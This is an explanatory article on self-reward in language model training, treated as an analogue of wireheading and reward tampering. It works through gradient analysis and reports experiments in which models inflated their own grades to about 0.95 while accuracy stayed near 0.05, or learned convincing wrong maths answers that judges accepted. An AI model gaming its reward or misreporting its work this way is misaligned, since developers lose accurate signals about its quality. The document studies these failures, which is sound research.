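# Self-reward in language models as an analogue of wireheading and reward tampering

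## Models that grade themselves and the meaning of wireheading

Self-reward is a way of training a language model on scores that the model itself supplies. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the scores come from outside the model, from a person, an answer key, a set of software tests, or a second network that imitates human judgement. Self-reward costs little and works on tasks that have no answer key. But the training that is supposed to improve the answers can also affect the scores, so some researchers compare self-reward with wireheading, an old worry about AI systems that take control of their own reward.

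### How a reward changes a model

A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Given a prompt, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks a token, and repeats until it has a complete answer. Researchers call the model in this role the policy. The reward is a number that some judge attaches to the finished answer, and training consists of changing the weights so that answers with higher rewards become more probable. The standard rule, as Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, write it (with slightly different letters), is the policy gradient:

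$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\hat{A}(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the weights, x for the prompt, y for the answer, and J for the average reward the policy earns. The policy gives that answer probability π_θ(y | x), and the gradient on the right is the direction to move the weights to make the answer more likely. The advantage, Â, sets how far to move and whether to go in that direction or the opposite one. It measures how much better the answer scored than a baseline, often the average score of several answers to the same prompt. If four answers score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.5, and the update makes the first two more likely and the last two less likely.

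This formula has no term for an answer's true quality, meaning how good it is by a standard the model does not control. True quality can influence the update only through the reward, so the update reinforces an answer that received a 1 by mistake just as strongly as one that deserved it.

A second common method starts from pairs of answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people say which of two answers they prefer, a separate reward model learns to predict those preferences as a single score, and the policy then trains against that score. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. Kuwata (2026) explains in *Japanese Handwriting Generation Based on Human Preference Feedback Using Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO adjusts the policy directly with one loss function computed on the preference pairs. In effect, the preferred answer gains probability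 relative to the rejected one. Yang and colleagues point out that the choice of optimiser is separate from the source of the pairs, which may be people, a reusable judge, or the model's own comparisons; the arithmetic is the same for all three.

### Three forms of self-reward

In the most direct form of self-reward, the model writes a grade after its answer. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026), a model first does a task, such as summarising a news story in one sentence, and then writes a number between 0 and 1 for how well it did. That number is the reward. Because the model wrote the grade, training changes the probability of the grade as well as the answer. Africa and Ting combine the log-probabilities of the two before taking the gradient step. A high grade therefore reinforces both the wording of the answer and the writing of high grades.

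A model can also judge its answers in a separate pass. The developer gives the finished answer back to the same model with a prompt asking for an evaluation, then turns the verdict into a reward. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, 2024) presents a training method based on this, using DPO. Yang and colleagues describe SSR-Zero, a translation system that alternates one pretrained model between translating and judging and rescales the judgements into rewards. In this form, the update trains the model on the answer, not the verdict. But the policy and the judge share weights, so an update meant for the answers can also change how the judge scores next time. A developer can prevent this by using a frozen copy of the model as the judge, but that judge will not improve during training.

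In the remaining form of self-reward, the model writes no judgement. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) sorts these rewards into two families. Certainty-based rewards are computed from the probabilities the model gave to tokens while it was writing. One of them, self-certainty, measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from being equal across all tokens, averaged over the answer, so the reward is high when the model puts nearly all its probability on one token at each step. Agreement-based rewards are computed by having the model answer the same question many times and treating the most common final answer as correct. If nine of sixteen samples end in 42, those nine get a reward of 1 and the other seven get 0, whether or not 42 is right. Both families assume that confidence or consensus goes along with correctness. Where that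 assumption fails, an overconfident policy may reinforce its own errors, as *DE-Venus* (2026), a paper on training with few labels, warns.

He and colleagues reserve the name "self-rewarding" for general-purpose methods like Yuan's, which they leave out of their study. But there is a good reason to use the name more broadly. In all three forms, the number that drives the update depends on the model's own weights, and the update changes those same weights unless the developer freezes a copy of them. People are still involved, though. Yang and colleagues observe that many self-trained judges start from supervised training and rely on prompts and scoring formats that people wrote.

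### Why developers want it

Developers have models grade themselves partly to save money. Every new training task with an outside reward needs an answer, a test or a preference label, and these are expensive to produce in expert fields. When developers first trained models with RLHF, human data was the only source of reliable feedback. Lambert, in *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*, says this changed quickly once models were good enough to write feedback themselves, which made experiments cheaper and faster. He puts that threshold at roughly the level of GPT-4 and considers earlier models such as Llama 2 too unreliable. The publisher Manning, in its summary of a textbook chapter on the subject, adds that human preference data is noisier but less biased. This difference matters for self-reward because noise tends to cancel over thousands of updates, while a bias pushes the weights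 the same way every time.

Developers would have other reasons to use self-grading even if labels were free. Creative writing and open-ended questions have no single right answer to check against, and reasoning traces have grown long enough to be slow to read. Yang and colleagues note that on tasks near or beyond expert difficulty, human evaluators may need a model's help to find the errors at all. Ground truth also becomes harder to obtain as models reach or pass human experts in specialised fields, as He and colleagues point out. Yuan goes further, arguing that a reward model built from human preferences may be limited by human performance, and that it cannot improve along with the policy if developers freeze it. A model that judges itself might get better at both performing tasks and judging the results.

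It might. The argument needs the judging to improve for reasons connected with true quality, and the formula above contains nothing that guarantees this.

### The rats and the word

The idea of wireheading goes back to an accident in a Montreal laboratory. James Olds, a psychologist with almost no experience of brain surgery, aimed an electrode at a rat's midbrain, but the tip ended up well forward of its target (Norgren, 2015, *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*). Olds put the rat on a table top and found that if he switched on the current when it was in a particular corner, it tended to go back there. When he changed the place, the rat's preference moved too. He and Peter Milner then built a box in which a rat could stimulate its own brain by pressing a bar, and they published the results in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*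 (Olds and Milner, 1954).

*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reports how often rats pressed the pedal in follow-up experiments. A rat that got no current stepped on the pedal about 25 times in its first hour, because the pedal lay in front of the only opening in the box, and at most five times an hour after that. With the current connected, the rate rose to 200 or more in the first hour, and with the electrode in the most effective spot it reached 7,000. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, then resumed at the same rate. Well-fed rats crossed an electrified grid to reach the pedal, and tolerated far more painful foot shocks than rats that had gone a day without food would accept to eat. The effect depended on where the electrode was placed. Some rats with electrodes further forward in the brain slowed down over a long session and seemed to have had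 enough.

Retellings often add that the rats forgot to eat, and *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) attributes that detail to the 1954 paper. The best-known starvation result came later, in 1965, when Routtenberg and Lindy gave rats access to food only in the chamber that held the lever, and the rats pressed the lever for the current and starved. The novelist Larry Niven coined the word "wirehead" in a 1969 novella.

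Olds thought that the current excited the same cells through which food and sex normally have their effect. The rat thus got the result of a reward without its usual cause, and AI researchers borrowed this part of the story. A designer rewards a system for signs that it has finished a task, and the worry is that the system will find a way to get the reward without doing the task. In one respect, self-reward resembles Olds's experiment more closely than most AI examples do. Olds, not the rat, installed the electrode and put the pedal in the box, and a developer who uses a model's own grade as its reward has done something similar.

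### Hacking, tampering, wireheading

The literature has three overlapping terms for reward that comes apart from the task, and authors draw the boundaries differently.

Reward hacking is the broadest term. It means gaining reward, by any route, in a way that does not serve the intended task. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes an agent that finds flaws in its reward function or task description and exploits shortcuts. According to *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), researchers have treated reward hacking as a practical safety problem since a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues; a formal definition followed in 2022.

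Reward tampering is a narrower term. Everitt and colleagues define it as inappropriate influence by the agent on the reward process itself, and they explicitly exclude "gaming" of a reward function. If a judge overrates long summaries, a policy that learns to pad its summaries is gaming the judge but not tampering with it, because the judge works just as it did before. They divide tampering into changing the reward function, for instance by rewriting the program that computes the score, and corrupting the information that the function receives about the world.

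Wireheading usually means seizing control of one's own reward signal instead of doing what the signal was meant to reward. Everitt and colleagues treat it as one kind of tampering with the reward function, in which the agent interferes with the function's code or output. Africa and Ting use the word more broadly, for any interference with how rewards are "computed or observed", and class it as a subset of reward hacking. Both accounts are compatible with treating tampering as a special case of reward hacking. They differ mainly in the scope of wireheading, which in Africa and Ting's sense covers most of what Everitt and colleagues call tampering.

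Individual cases are harder to classify than the definitions suggest. Africa and Ting's example of ordinary reward hacking is a robot gripper that learned to hover between a camera and an object, so that it appeared to be holding the object. But the gripper gave the judge misleading information about the world, which closely resembles the second kind of tampering in Everitt and colleagues' scheme, and arguably wireheading in Africa and Ting's own. Everitt and colleagues concede that such cases cannot be classified from behaviour alone. Whether something counts as tampering with a reward function depends on which part of the system one regards as the reward function, and on what the designers assumed the agent would leave alone.

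Self-reward makes these categories hard to tell apart, since the policy and the judge may be the same network. If a model learns to write "1.0" after every summary, it controls its reward signal, and Africa and Ting call this wireheading. If its answers drift towards a style that the judge already overrates, it is gaming the reward. If the judge becomes more lenient because its weights changed along with the policy's, the reward process has changed, but it is unclear whether this is tampering, because no output of the model was aimed at the judge. The label affects what a developer should do next. Africa and Ting argue that ordinary reward hacking calls for a better-specified reward, while wireheading calls for a system in which the agent cannot control its reward signal.

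### Two questions

The first questions to settle about self-reward are whether a model can raise its reward by corrupting its judge and whether training leads it to do so. Answering them takes both theory and experiment, and the answers don't depend on what the model wants. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its observed reward. This definition doesn't require the agent to have a desire or a plan.

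What goes on inside the model is a further question, and Olds faced a similar one with his rats. He first thought they might be pressing the pedal out of some compulsion produced by the small box, rather than to get the current. So he tested rats in a maze with the pedal at the far end. The first run of each day, before the rat had received any current that day, took over 100 seconds on the first day and 12 on the fourth. Olds concluded that the rats were running to a goal. But a well-drilled habit of running that maze might have produced similar times, so the times alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

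In a language model, the goal-like possibility is an internal evaluator, which is a representation of how well things are going that causally affects what the model writes next. The habit-like possibility is a self-reinforcing disposition, a tendency that training strengthens because it is already strong, with no evaluation guiding behaviour. Either could produce a model that gives itself full marks. But if the old ways of getting high scores stopped working, a model with an evaluator might pursue them by new means, and there would be no reason to expect this of a model with only the habit.

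## Three ways to raise a self-given reward without better work

A model can corrupt its judge only if its actions affect the judge. Everitt and colleagues built a formal setting for studying such effects, and self-reward fits it with some adjustments. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward the designer meant to give and the reward the agent gets are the same, but this setting separates them.

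### A reward function the agent can change

In a standard Markov decision process, the world is in some state at each time step, the agent takes an action, and the action influences the next state. A fixed function turns each state into a reward. Everitt and colleagues let the parameters of that function change over time:

$$R_t = R(S_t;\Theta_t), \qquad R^*_t = R(S_t;\Theta_*)$$

Here S_t is the state at time t, Θ_t is the implemented parameters (the settings of the reward function that is actually running), and Θ_* is the intended parameters. The agent observes the reward R_t, while R*_t is the reward the designer's intended function would have given. The implemented parameters can change between steps because a user corrects them or because the agent's actions alter them.

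An action can then affect reward along two causal paths. It can change the state of the world, which the reward function scores, or it can change the parameters Θ so that the function gives a higher reward for the same state. Designers want reward to come through the state, because they benefit from what happens in the world and rarely from the value of a parameter.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small gridworld in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds towards a goal area. Its reward is

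$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond},t}\cdot(\text{diamonds in goal}) + \Theta_{\text{rock},t}\cdot(\text{rocks in goal})$$

and each parameter is either +1 or −1. The designer wants diamonds and no rocks, so the intended values are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but the parameters start out the wrong way round. If the agent passes the tile where the user stands, the user sets them right. Two more tiles represent the parameters themselves, and stepping on one flips its sign. An agent that maximises observed reward does best by getting both parameters to +1, for instance by avoiding the user and flipping the diamond parameter, and then pushing rocks and diamonds alike into the goal. The grid holds one diamond and two rocks, so a full goal area pays 3 per step with the altered parameters. With the intended parameters, the most it can pay is 1.

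Everitt and colleagues give two cautions about this kind of analysis. First, an arrow in a causal diagram means only that one thing can affect another, so an analyst can use the diagram to rule out an incentive but not to establish one. For example, if the reward function already gave the maximum reward in every state, the arrow from action to parameters would still be there, but the agent would gain nothing by tampering. Second, whether an action counts as tampering depends on the designer's assumptions, which here are that the agent won't walk around the user or step on the parameter tiles. Without those assumptions, using the tiles would be an ordinary way to solve the grid.

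In self-reward, the answer takes the place of the action and the judge's weights take the place of Θ. If the policy and the judge share weights, there is a path from answer to judge, because training on the answer changes those weights. To tell whether training makes the judge more lenient, one also has to look at the gradient.

### The two parts of the gradient

The quantity that self-reward appears to maximise is the average score the model gives to its own answers:

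$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[R_\theta(x,y)\right]$$

The weights θ appear twice in this expression, once in the policy that produces y and once in the judge that scores it. For a single prompt, J is a sum over answers of probability times score, so the product rule splits its gradient into two terms:

$$\nabla J = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[R_\theta(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]}_{\text{answer-side}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla R_\theta(x,y)\right]}_{\text{judge-side}}$$

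The answer-side term is the ordinary policy gradient, which holds the scores fixed and shifts probability towards answers that score well. The judge-side term holds the answers fixed and changes the scores, so a system that followed it would learn to give higher scores to whatever it already writes. This is the closest thing in self-reward to stepping on a parameter tile to change the reward.

The judge-side term isn't harmful in itself. In *REAL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove the same split for a model that learns to predict reference scores for pieces of text. Their reward falls as the squared distance between prediction and reference grows, so the judge-side term pulls the prediction towards the reference. Self-reward has no reference score, so nothing in the term stops the scores from rising.

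Zhang and colleagues also point out that standard methods assume the judge-side term is zero. Self-reward methods often make it zero with stop-gradient, an operation that treats the score as a constant after the software computes it from the current weights. *Momentum for Reasoning* (2026) does this with scores derived from the model's own signals and recomputes them under the updated policy at the next iteration. *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* (2026) also uses stop-gradient. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) writes out both terms for a reward that depends on the model's own success rate, but its implementation treats that rate as a constant.

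With the judge-side term gone, training no longer performs gradient ascent on J. Each step improves the answers by the current judge's scores, but also changes the judge used in the next step. *Performative Prediction* (2020) studies a similar loop, in which a model's predictions alter the data it later receives. In the version it calls repeated gradient descent, each step follows an objective set by the previous model. Such a process can settle at a stable point, where further retraining changes nothing, but *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that stable models need not be optimal.

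Missing the optimum is partly an advantage for self-reward, because the highest possible J is reached by a judge that gives everything full marks, and stop-gradient removes the direct incentive to become that judge. The loop may still not settle anywhere useful. The known convergence results need conditions, such as strong convexity, that neural networks don't meet, and a stable point would guarantee only that the answers score well with the judge.

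### Grade inflation

The judge-side term comes back when the model writes its grade as part of the output and the developer trains on the grade as well as the answer. Let g be the written grade. The score of an answer is then the average grade the model would give it, and the gradient of that average is

$$\nabla R_\theta(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{g\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y)}\left[g\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(g\mid x,y)\right]$$

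When a developer includes the log-probability of the grade in the update, as Africa and Ting do, the update directly raises the probability of writing high numbers, even if it treats the number g as a constant. Leaving the grade's tokens out of the update removes this direct effect.

Africa and Ting describe the situation as a self-grading decision process in which each action consists of an answer y and a grade g. The implemented reward is g, while the intended reward is the true quality of y. They also prove a more general result (Lemma 1) about any agent that can control what its reward function observes. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that a wireheading action is available in every state and always yields an observed reward of 1, and that every task-focused action yields at most r_task on average, where r_task is less than 1. Then the wireheading action is strictly better than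 any task-focused action in every state, however much the agent discounts the future.

The proof is short. Let γ be the discount factor, so that a reward k steps away counts for γ^k of its face value. An agent that wireheads at every step collects 1 + γ + γ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1−γ), and no policy can do better. An agent that does one honest step gets at most r_task for it, and from then on at most 1/(1−γ), discounted by one step. The difference is at least

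$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \left(r_{\text{task}} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right) = 1 - r_{\text{task}} > 0$$

With r_task at 0.2 and γ at 0.9, wireheading is worth 10 and an honest first step at most 9.2.

The result follows almost directly from the assumptions. They include an action that earns more immediate reward than any honest one, and because that action is available in every state, an honest step can't lead anywhere better. If a developer audited some grades and stopped rewarding a model it caught inflating them, wireheading would reduce future reward and the proof would no longer hold. The inequality also stops being strict when honest work can earn full marks. A model that always adds single digits correctly and grades itself truthfully earns the same reward as one that writes "1.0" regardless of its answer.

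The lemma also doesn't determine how good the answer is. An excellent summary and a nonsensical one earn the same reward if both are graded 1, so the reward no longer favors better answers, but the lemma gives no reason to expect answers to get worse. It doesn't show that training will find the optimal policy either. Evidence on that has to come from experiments, including Africa and Ting's, in which grades rose without matching gains in accuracy.

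Training updates can make a model inflate its grades more often without improving its work. Suppose a model can't tell its better summaries from its worse ones, so its honest grade for every summary is 0.2. It initially reports that grade half the time and 1 the other half. Let p be the probability that it reports 1, controlled by a single adjustable number z (a logit) through p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The average reward is 0.2 + 0.8p, and its slope with respect to z is 0.8p(1−p), or 0.2 at p = 0.5. The slope with respect to anything that would improve the summary is zero, because the grade doesn't depend on the summary.

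Updates on individual samples also raise z. With a baseline of 0.6, the average of the two grades, an inflated sample has an advantage of +0.4 and is reinforced, while an honest one has an advantage of −0.4 and is discouraged. Training also reinforces the summary that came with the inflated grade, but the effects on summaries cancel out on average.

The result is less stark if the model can recognise good work. Suppose it honestly grades strong summaries 0.6 and weak ones 0.2, and writes each kind half the time. At p = 0.5, the slope towards inflating is 0.15 and the slope towards writing strong summaries is 0.05, so the model learns both but learns to inflate faster. Once it inflates 90% of its grades, the slope towards strong summaries has fallen to 0.01, because only the remaining 10% of grades depend on the summary's quality. If every grade eventually reaches 1, all advantages are zero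 and learning stops.

### Judge drift

When the developer collects verdicts in a separate pass and trains only on the answers, the judge can still change as a side effect. A training step of size η on answer y, with advantage A, moves the weights by ηA∇log π_θ(y | x). To a first approximation, the score of some other answer y′ to a prompt x′ therefore changes by

$$\Delta R(x',y') \approx \eta A\;\nabla R_\theta(x',y')\cdot\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

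The dot product is positive when the weight changes that make y more likely also raise the score of y′, negative when they lower it, and zero if the judge is a frozen copy or a separate network. The mathematics does not determine its sign. Learning to write correct proofs might make a model stricter with faulty ones, which is roughly what Yuan hoped for from self-rewarding models. It might also make the model more likely to accept anything in the style it has just learned.

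A simpler case, in which the judge never changes, gives some evidence that such side effects run in both directions. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny transformer on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. Their checker accepted the right answer to each problem and one designated wrong answer. In some runs every problem had its own wrong answer, and in others several or all of the problems shared one. Before training, about 0.13 of the rewarded probability went to wrong answers. That share fell to 0.025 when every problem had its own wrong answer, and ended at 0.160 when all 64 shared the same one.

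The rise to 0.160 is within the error bars, though a clear increase appeared at a higher learning rate. The comparison with a control policy that had separate parameters for each problem matters more for judge drift. In that control, the number of problems sharing a wrong answer made almost no difference, so it was the shared weights that spread the effect from one problem to another. About 13% of the couplings between problems were negative before training, meaning that raising or lowering an answer's probability on one problem moved it the opposite way on another. A judge's verdict is also a token that the network assigns a probability to, so updates to answers should affect it by the same mechanism, but one would have to measure the size and sign of that coupling.

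Even if the judge does become more lenient, training may not reward the change. The reason is the baseline, when it is the average score of a group of answers to the same prompt. Batjargal and Tomuro (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, give the usual formula for the advantage of answer i:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu_r}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

where μ_r and σ_r are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the group and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose the judge adds the same amount c to every score. The mean also rises by c, the spread stays the same, and c drops out. Four answers that scored 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 have the same advantages if they score 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Preference pairs behave similarly, because only the order of the two answers counts. Uniform leniency thus raises the average reward on the developer's chart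 without adding anything to the update, and training doesn't directly select for it.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proves a related result that makes the condition explicit. The average of ∇log π over the policy's own choices is always zero, because probabilities add up to 1. An offset that is independent of the choice being trained therefore vanishes from the expected update. This argument fails if the choice itself causes the offset, as in grade inflation, where an inflated grade raises only its own sample's reward. The argument still applies to uniform judge drift, because the judge becomes more lenient only after the update, and equally so toward all the answers in the next group, whichever answer caused the drift.

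This cancellation has limits. If scores can't go above 1, adding 0.3 to the same four answers gives 1, 1, 0.8 and 0.6, which erases the difference between the best two. If the developer accepts every answer above a fixed threshold, more answers pass when the judge is lenient. Drift is also unlikely to be uniform. When a judge becomes more lenient towards one kind of answer than another, the baseline doesn't cancel the difference, and the policy moves towards the favoured kind. If training on that kind of answer raises its score further, the policy is pushed further towards it.

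### Error exploitation

A policy can also learn to give answers that its judge already overrates. This can happen even if the judge stays fixed and shares no weights with the policy, because the answer-side term alone can raise the reward.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, isolated this effect in a system where one model both wrote and judged answers to school maths problems. After training, Zhou gave the model's wrong answers to a frozen copy of the original judge. The share it accepted had risen from 0.65 to 0.89 for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 0.44 to 0.93 for one with 8 billion, while the number of wrong answers had barely changed. Since the frozen judge could not have drifted, the answers must have become more convincing. Judges from other model families also accepted more of them, with the share rising from 0.48 to 0.57 for a Llama judge and from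 0.76 to 0.92 for a Gemma one. The accepted answers were tidy but contained arithmetic errors, and they were shorter on average than before, so the model wasn't simply padding them.

How far this can go depends on how often the policy is wrong. Zhou measures the judge-truth gap, the share of answers the judge accepts minus the share that are correct:

$$\text{gap} = (1-a)\,f - a\,m \;\le\; 1-a$$

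where a is the policy's accuracy, f is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, and m is the share of correct answers it rejects. A policy that is right 90% of the time can't open a gap of more than 0.1, whatever its judge is like. Zhou found the largest gaps in models that had to answer without reasoning first, which kept their accuracy low. In one such model the gap reached 0.735, against a ceiling of 0.791. When a model of the same size was free to reason, its accuracy was 0.836 and the gap only 0.086.

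Dividing by σ_r in the group formula can make this worse. Two answers scoring 0.51 and 0.49 get almost the same advantages as two scoring 1 and 0, so a trivial difference in the judge's scores can produce a full-sized update. This matters most when the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, because the score differences then can't reflect whether the final answer is right. In the experiments in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), 57% of training groups had either eight right answers or eight wrong ones.

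But those experiments also show that error exploitation isn't inevitable. The judge was calibrated: its scores roughly matched the actual chance that an answer was correct, and this remained true as the policy changed. Over 25,600 samples per run, the judge tended to score slightly low, and the average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. A policy can exploit only the errors that score an answer too high, and only if it samples answers that trigger them.

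### Are convincing wrong answers a form of tampering?

Everitt and colleagues use another gridworld to illustrate tampering with a reward function's input. The agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens, so the reward function counts diamonds that aren't there. They define input tampering as changing the relationship between the facts that matter to the task and what the reward function observes, beyond the range the designer intended. They consider it a form of gaming.

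In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026), small agents learned to unlock a door with a key, with extra reward for reducing a set of internal "needs". Metoyer then retrained them with a free action that set every need to zero just before the program computed the reward. Their average success over training was 0.136 with this action and 0.829 without it. Metoyer classes the action as input tampering because it changes the need levels used to compute the reward.

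One could also describe a convincing wrong answer as input tampering. What matters is whether the answer is correct, but the judge observes the text. The designer assumed that text which looks right usually is right, and training has weakened that relationship. But plain gaming seems the better description for Zhou's maths problems, because the judge had enough information to reject the wrong answers and used it badly. When Zhou made the same model commit to its own solution first, with the candidate answer still in view, it accepted only 1.2% of the wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when the prompt merely told it to recompute the answer. The case for input tampering is stronger when an answer misreports something the judge can't see, such as whether a program passed its tests.

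Grade inflation is harder to classify because the answer depends on what counts as the reward function. If the function is the line of code that reads the grade, an inflated grade is false input. If it is the model's own grading behaviour, training has changed the function.

### Where the comparison with a tampering agent fails

The gridworld agent walks to a parameter tile because its reward is summed over many time steps, including those after it has altered the reward function. Self-reward on single answers has no such sum. The judge scores each answer before the update, so an answer gets no credit if the updated judge scores the next one higher. Gradient descent follows the slope at the current weights and doesn't search across possible updates for the one that would produce the most lenient judge.

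This objection doesn't apply to grade inflation, because the tampering raises the reward within the same output and needs no foresight. Judge drift fits the comparison much less well, because when scores are held constant, leniency is a side effect that may build up or cancel out. Error exploitation doesn't change the judge at all.

Uesato and colleagues distinguish an algorithm's update incentives, which concern the direction in which each step pushes the policy, from its convergence incentives, which concern the behaviour it ends up with. They tested several algorithms in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples and the feedback was stored in blocks that the agents could push around. Agents trained on long-run reward tampered with the blocks in 78% of episodes. Agents trained only on immediate approval of each action did so in 18% or 26%, depending on the algorithm, mostly when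 they came across a block on their way to an apple rather than by seeking one out. Self-reward on single answers is similarly short-sighted, so one would expect it to find grade inflation easily but not to steer towards a more lenient judge.

Training does not reliably find the optimal behaviour, even without look-ahead. In an earlier study by Metoyer, agents learned to press a button that reset their needs, and they stopped solving the task, although solving it would have earned more under the reward they had. The better policy took longer to discover than the button, which was easy to reach.

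A developer can accidentally restore the missing foresight. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, found that whether a learner exploits its influence on its own future inputs depends on the learning algorithm. An incentive that stays hidden under ordinary training can appear when an outer loop tunes the learner according to its results. Choosing among training runs by their average self-given score is such an outer loop. If the judge became more lenient in one run and stricter in another, the lenient run has the higher average and the developer keeps it. The group baseline doesn't prevent this, because the developer compares raw scores. On tasks with an answer key, using a held-out key to choose between runs avoids the problem.

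## Training experiments in which the model's own grade or verdict is the reward

A model can learn to inflate its grades only if it is trained on the grades as well as the answers. If it is trained only on the answers, a rising reward must come from better answers, answers that exploit the judge's errors, or drift in how the judge grades. Researchers have tried both designs, mostly on tasks with an answer key, so that they could compare the reward with true quality.

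### Grades that are part of the output

Africa and Ting trained two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news stories in one sentence. They also measured the accuracy of each answer without using the model's opinion. They checked whether the review and arithmetic answers were right, and scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary on a scale from 0 to 1.

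There were three training conditions. In Control runs, the accuracy score was the reward and the model wrote no grade. In Honest runs, the model graded its answers, but the reward was still the accuracy score. In Selfgrade runs, the grade was the reward. Honest and Selfgrade runs used the same prompts, so they differed only in whether the grade set the reward. Training used REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient, with a running average of past rewards as the baseline. Each run lasted 500 rounds of one answer each and cycled through 100 examples, so the model saw each example five times.

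On summarisation, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade run climbed to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05. In the Control run, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting measure grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. Under Selfgrade, it peaked at about 0.92 on summarisation and was about 0.20 on film reviews. The update covered the grade, so training could raise the reward directly by inflating grades, and it did so within 500 rounds.

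In the Honest runs, where inflated grades earned no reward, inflation was still about 0.55 on summarisation, which leaves roughly 0.37 for the effect of making the grade the reward. On the other two tasks, it was near zero or negative. Africa and Ting interpret the 0.55 as overconfidence that the model already had. Part of it may instead come from the measure. A good summary gets a low ROUGE score if its wording differs from the reference, and even strong summarisers score well below 1 on this dataset. A model that grades a decent summary 0.7 may therefore be using an ordinary scale of quality rather than overrating its work. The Honest runs also trained the model on its grades without rewarding accuracy, because the update reinforced whatever grade accompanied an answer that beat the baseline.

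Africa and Ting suggest that inflation is worst on ambiguous tasks because honest work earns less reward there, which makes the certain reward from a high grade more attractive. But a grade can't go above 1, so inflation can't exceed 1 minus accuracy. A model that classifies 80% of reviews correctly has an inflation of 0.20 if it writes "1.0" every time. The model could therefore be inflating its grades as readily on film reviews as on summaries, with a smaller figure for reviews only because it is right more often.

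The more serious limitation is that a Selfgrade run rewards good summaries only if the model happens to grade them higher, and this stopped mattering once every grade was near 1. The experiment shows that training raises the grade when the grade is the reward, but it can't show that a model will sacrifice good work for high grades, because the model had almost no reward to lose by summarizing badly. A run that rewarded both high grades and good summaries, say with the average of the grade and the accuracy score, would test that. A second run could keep the grade as the reward but leave the grade's tokens out of the update, which would show how much of the rise depends on training the model to write high numbers.

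Mistral's arithmetic results are open to a similar doubt. In its Selfgrade run, Mistral inflated its grades but still got about 75% of the sums right. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat the task and the inflated grade as additive sources of reward. But a model of this size may well have learned single-digit arithmetic before the experiment, and it could keep the skill for 500 rounds without any reward for using it. Africa and Ting also don't report how many times they repeated each run, so the contrast with Llama, which mostly abandoned its tasks, may be partly chance.

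### Verdicts on maths answers

Zhou used the other design, which does not train the verdict itself. The models came from Qwen3, Alibaba's open-weight family, and had between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. The same model then acted as a strict grader without an answer key and scored each answer from 0 to 1, with 0.5 or more counting as acceptance. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected ones to the same question and trained the model on the pairs with DPO, usually for two rounds. Zhou measured true accuracy with a separate answer key that neither the policy nor the judge ever saw.

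The model had to answer in a short structured format with its reasoning mode switched off. Zhou chose this format to keep accuracy low, so that the judge would have plenty of wrong answers to accept.

On all 1,319 test questions, the share of its own answers that the 4-billion-parameter model accepted rose from 0.716 to 0.938, averaged over three seeds (runs that differ only in their random numbers). Its accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202. In the seed for which Zhou breaks down the verdicts, the judge accepted about 96% of right answers before and after training, but its acceptance of wrong answers rose from 65% to 91%. By the end, acceptance was therefore almost no evidence that an answer was right. Zhou doesn't specify whether the judge in these measurements used the original or updated weights.

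A control experiment rewarded answers for matching the answer key and kept everything else the same. The gap between acceptance and accuracy moved by less than 0.01, so DPO alone doesn't produce the effect. With the judge's verdict as the reward, acceptance rose by 0.14 in the same comparison. Self-reward didn't improve the answers, but even the control's perfect reward raised accuracy by only 0.03, so no reward would have improved them much in this format.

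In the short format, training brought the judge-truth gap close to Zhou's upper limit of 1 minus accuracy. Across the four model sizes, accuracy before training was 0.18 to 0.42 on a 128-question sample, and the final gaps were 0.53 to 0.64. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the model was right 89% of the time and the gap ended slightly below zero.

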